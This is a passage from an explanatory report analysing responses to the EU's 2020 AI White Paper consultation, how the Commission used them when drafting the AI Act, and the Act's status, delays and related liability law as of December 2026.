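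DIGITALEUROPE replied that the GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already applied, and that the technology had valuable uses, such as finding missing children, fighting crime, removing illegal images from the internet and letting people into buildings. The last two are weak arguments against this ban because they don't normally require scanning crowds in a public place, as searching for a missing child might. But DIGITALEUROPE wanted a trained person to make any decision affecting someone's rights and a competent body to oversee surveillance. AmCham EU also wanted to allow the technology, with guidance to give people confidence in it.

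The Council of Europe secretariat took a middle position. It saw a serious threat to privacy but was open to specific, temporary and geographically limited uses, for example against terrorism. It listed safeguards such as a strict purpose, accurate data, limits on storage and independent oversight. Such limits might not last once the cameras and databases were in place. EDRi had warned of "function creep", in which a system introduced for one purpose is gradually used for others.

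NGOs disagreed about whether to ban facial recognition in public spaces. GPD asked for restrictions and safeguards, while Access Now wanted to ban biometric processing in such spaces, as well as systems that infer emotions from faces.

### Voluntary labelling

Just over half of respondents (50.5%) thought a voluntary label would be useful for AI that was not high-risk. The other 49.5% may include respondents with no opinion as well as opponents.

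The position papers were less favourable to the label. Renda and colleagues counted at least 52 that addressed it, of which at least 21 were sceptical and at least eight were explicitly in favour. At least 11 business associations and three smaller companies were sceptical, because of the cost or because they doubted that the label would work. But most of the large companies that raised the subject, at least four, tended to support it. This may be because a large company can spread the cost of a label over more sales, but four companies are too few to establish a pattern.

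Many of the doubts about labelling concerned missing details. AmCham EU thought a label might increase trust but asked who would supervise it and whether it would become a general requirement for all AI systems. DIGITALEUROPE called labelling "premature" but thought it could help customers compare products. Some other respondents expected a label to confuse consumers.

Some critics of the voluntary label wanted less regulation and others wanted more. EDRi and Valenti and Beltrà both answered "rather not" because they feared that voluntary schemes would replace or weaken legal duties, not because of the burden on companies. Valenti and Beltrà suggested compulsory labels for automated systems used by the state, with information on the data and human oversight. The Council of Europe secretariat was also open to compulsory labels in some areas, such as education and social networks.

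### The definition of AI

Respondents also disagreed about which software a law on AI should cover. The White Paper had no explicit definition of its own, so Renda and colleagues compared the position papers with the definition written by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group. That definition covers systems that learn from data and systems that reason with symbolic rules, but does not expressly include simpler automated decision-making.

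At least 37 papers called the expert group's definition of AI too broad, and at least 27 called it too narrow. Among business respondents, at least 24 found it too broad and five too narrow. NGOs and academic respondents more often found it too narrow. At least eight NGOs called it too narrow and four too broad, while six academic respondents called it too narrow and one too broad. DIGITALEUROPE was an exception among business associations in supporting the definition.

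Companies feared that a broad definition would bring ordinary software under the new law and create legal uncertainty. At least 11 papers called for covering only machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data, while at least 15 called for adding simpler automated decision-making. A welfare office that rejects claims using a fixed points formula illustrates the case for the broader definition. The formula doesn't learn from data, but a person it wrongly rejects loses the same benefits as someone wrongly rejected by a neural network.

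## How the answers were used in drafting the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, ten months after the consultation closed. It often cited the answers in its preparatory documents but rarely showed that they had changed a decision. It also had other reasons to act. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in 2019, before she became Commission President, and the Commission noted repeated calls for action from the European Parliament and national leaders.

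### From the summary report to the proposal

The Commission published a short summary report in July 2020, about a month after the consultation closed. It gave only questionnaire figures, which the Commission labelled preliminary. The text answers and position papers still needed analysis.

Later that month the Commission published an inception impact assessment, an early outline of a planned law and the main options for it. The assessment received more than 130 comments in a separate round of feedback, so the questionnaire percentages do not include them.

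In November 2020 the European Commission published a final report to replace the preliminary one. It also put all the responses online, so outside researchers can make their own counts.

The supporting study by Renda and colleagues added the analysis of the text answers and position papers. They also reviewed research on harm from AI, compared the rules of other countries and estimated the cost of the new requirements, subjects on which a consultation gives little evidence. They completed the manuscript in April 2021, the month of the proposal, but the Commission must have had some of their results earlier because it used their counts of position papers in its impact assessment.

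#### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the Commission, checks the quality of draft impact assessments before the Commission proposes a law. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains the Board's two opinions on the AI Act. The Board received the first draft of the impact assessment on 18 November 2020, discussed it on 16 December and gave a negative opinion, so the Commission had to revise the draft and submit it again.

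The Board's main criticisms were that the draft did not explain how the law would fit with new liability rules, gave too little detail on the content of the options, and left it unclear whether costs would keep small companies out of the market. The Board also asked the Commission to "better use the results of the stakeholder consultation" and to reflect the views of smaller companies and relevant minorities.

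The published impact assessment has boxes headed "Stakeholders views" throughout, many with separate figures for companies, citizens and civil society. These boxes were probably at least partly a response to the Board's request. They made it easier to see where the Commission had gone against a group's preference.

The Commission submitted a revised draft on 23 February 2021, and the Board's second opinion was positive. The Board did not repeat its criticism about the consultation, but it still objected that the draft did not justify its cost figures or give their sources. It asked the Commission to explain where and why these figures differed from those in the supporting study.

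### The five options

In its impact assessment, the European Commission compared five options with a baseline of no new AI law.

| Option | What it would do | Commission's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary EU label for AI systems that meet five requirements | Makers of risky systems could simply not apply |
| 2 | Regulate particular uses or sectors through separate laws | Effective for those uses, but incomplete and possibly inconsistent |
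| 3 | Set mandatory requirements for high-risk AI in a single law | Effective at a moderate cost |
| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct for other AI to option 3 | Preferred option |
| 4 | Apply the mandatory requirements to all AI | Most protective, but disproportionately expensive |

Options 2, 3, 3+ and 4 also included bans on a few practices, such as general-purpose social scoring by public authorities, in which the state rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour. The White Paper had not proposed these bans. The Commission cited support for them from its expert group and from an open letter by more than 60 NGOs, so the bans came at least partly from outside the consultation. It rejected the NGOs' requests to ban predictive policing and the use of AI in border control and in allocating benefits, arguing that these uses could be beneficial with safeguards.

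Cost was the main reason the Commission preferred option 3+ to option 4. It estimated that requirements for all AI could cost up to about €3 billion in 2025, compared with €100 million to €500 million for high-risk AI alone. It started from a high forecast of €65 billion for AI investment in the EU and assumed that compliance would add 4% to 5%. It also assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The EU had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, so this share was an informed guess. A longer list would have reduced the difference in cost between the two options.

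#### Where the Commission cited the consultation

The Commission used the answers on existing law as evidence that the EU needed to act. They are evidence against keeping the baseline and, less directly, against a voluntary label, which would leave existing law unchanged.

It also cited strong support for the requirements on data, records, information, robustness and human oversight. This was little help in choosing between the five options because all of them could include these requirements. The highest-rated questionnaire item, "clear liability and safety rules", was not among the five requirements. The Commission planned to deal with liability in separate legislation.

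The best evidence for option 3 came from the question on scope, in which 42.5% of respondents wanted to limit new requirements to high-risk AI and 30.6% did not. Small and medium-sized companies favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it. The 30.6% came closest to supporting option 4, but the Commission did not mention them when it described that option.

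The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) has a section on which stakeholders supported which policy option. It mainly reports the consultation's results on scope. Industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the scope of the requirements, while citizens and civil society were more likely to disagree. But the consultation did not ask respondents to choose between the five options, or ask about codes of conduct, which are the only difference between options 3 and 3+.

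The position papers had some influence on smaller parts of the plan. At least 19 papers discussed regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. The Commission included sandboxes in its proposal, but at least 12 member states had also supported them in their national strategies.

### Four answers compared with the proposal

#### The two-part high-risk test

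The White Paper's test for high-risk AI required both a risky sector and a risky use. Of the 449 respondents who answered the question about this test, 59% supported it, but the Commission's proposal replaced it with two separate tests. An AI system that served as a safety component of a product would be high-risk if the product already needed an outside assessment under EU safety law. Any other system would be high-risk if its use was on a list, which included recruitment and credit scoring.

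The European Commission explained that the broad sector in which AI was used was a poor indicator of risk. Document management software in the courts, for example, could be low-risk even though justice was a sensitive sector. To draw up its list of high-risk uses, the Commission began with 132 uses of AI from a draft international standards report and added others from sources including Parliament and the consultation. It then applied ten criteria, including the extent of the harm, the number of people at risk, whether they could opt out and whether the outcome was reversible.

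Many position papers had criticised the sector test, and the change addressed their complaint about dangerous uses in unlisted sectors. But the Commission did not cite those papers as its reason, so they may only have confirmed a view it already held. The change also went against Parliament's October 2020 proposal to keep a test based on both sectors and uses.

#### Remote biometric identification

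The proposal followed the most common questionnaire answer on remote biometric identification in public spaces. Of the respondents, 29.2% wanted no use of these systems there until the EU had a specific guideline or law, and 28% wanted a complete ban. If everyone answered the question, the difference was only about 15 respondents.

The Commission proposed to ban police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, except to search for specific victims, such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat, such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Other remote biometric identification would be classed as high-risk. This was the specific legislation that the 29.2% had asked for, but they had not specified in their answer how strict it should be, so a much more permissive law would have matched it equally well.

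The Commission rejected a complete ban because it would prevent justified security uses. It described the ban as a request from "some civil society organisations", which understates the support for it. Among citizens, 55.4% chose a ban, compared with 29.5% of civil society organisations. If the citizen and overall percentages both include everyone who completed a questionnaire, about 225 of the 340 respondents who wanted a ban were citizens. Businesses most often had no opinion (30.2%).

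#### Checks before and after sale

The Commission followed the 62% of respondents who wanted checks both before and after sale. Only 3% wanted checks after sale alone. Under its proposal, makers would carry out or obtain a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, and market surveillance authorities could later inspect the system, demand changes or take it off the market.

The proposal was closer to what businesses wanted on the question of who should do the first check. Outside assessment had more support overall, but businesses preferred self-assessment. The Commission chose self-assessment for most high-risk systems that were not part of a regulated product, such as recruitment software. It required assessment by an outside body for products that already needed it and for remote biometric identification, although in some of these cases makers could check their own systems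 if they followed official technical standards.

The Commission argued that the AI sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was still developing. This was a reasonable concern in 2021, since requiring outside checks before there were enough qualified auditors would have caused delays. But it justifies only postponing outside assessment, and under self-assessment a job applicant depends on the developer's judgement until an authority investigates. As a partial safeguard, the Commission proposed a public database in which developers would register such systems.

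#### The voluntary label

The proposal departed from the most common answer on voluntary labelling, with 50.5% saying a label would be useful and 34% disagreeing. National governments in the Council, ministries from 14 member states and Parliament had also called for a voluntary label or supported the idea.

The Commission gave several reasons for dropping the proposed label for low-risk AI systems. The label might be too complex and expensive for smaller companies, and consumers might confuse it with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Writing standards for a very large number of low-risk systems would also take a long time. The Commission listed "mixed reactions" in the consultation last. That description fits the position papers, in which sceptics outnumbered supporters, but not the questionnaire responses.

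Codes of conduct replaced the label. Industry groups would write them without the Commission's approval, and companies could choose whether to join. A company that falsely claimed to follow a code would commit an unfair commercial practice. The questionnaire had no question about such codes, so the change cannot be traced to it.

### Whether stakeholders were "largely supportive"

The Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum to the proposal that stakeholders were "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". This is accurate if intervention means any action to fill gaps in the law. About 75% of respondents either saw gaps or wanted new legislation, and only 3% considered existing law fully sufficient.

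The Commission was proposing new legislation, but only 42% of respondents had explicitly asked for it. Even among academic and research institutions, 48% saw a need for a new law and another 35% saw only gaps in existing law. The Commission was more careful in its executive summary, writing that the main groups agreed "that legislative gaps exist or that new legislation is needed", with a smaller majority among businesses.

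One figure in the impact assessment probably exaggerates business opposition. The European Commission reported that 16% of small and medium-sized companies considered existing law sufficient. It also reported that these companies made up 13% of all respondents with that view, about double their share of the whole sample. About 36 of the 1,215 respondents (3%) held that view, and 13% of them would be around five companies. Five of the roughly 80 such companies in the sample would be about 6%, so the 16% may be a mistake.

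### The law in December 2026

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Parliament and the Council kept the proposal's risk-based structure but made several changes. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The 2020 questionnaire had no separate question about such models.

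They also exempted some listed systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. This partly restores the White Paper's idea that a system should meet two conditions to count as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, public bodies and some companies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. The Commission had rejected this duty in 2021 because it expected GDPR assessments to cover the same effects.

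The Act now bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*. They include real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces, still with exceptions, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. In 2020, Access Now had asked for a broader ban on emotion recognition. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

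Most duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's notice to clients. Another law firm, Cooley, reported that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The new dates are:

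- 2 December 2027 for listed uses
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A shortage of technical standards was one reason for the delay. In 2021 the Commission expected many of them to be ready within three to four years. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research found that the bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but people affected by high-risk systems must wait longer for the Act's protection.

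#### Liability

The EU revised the Product Liability Directive in 2024, as 60.7% of respondents had wanted. The new version applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, and can make a manufacturer liable for a defect that an update causes. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. The injured person must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, although consumer representatives had wanted a full reversal of the burden of proof.

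In the consultation, 63% wanted to adapt national liability rules for at least some AI. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to obtain evidence and prove that someone's fault had led to the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Without the directive, a patient injured because a hospital used diagnostic software carelessly must still rely on national law to claim against the hospital.
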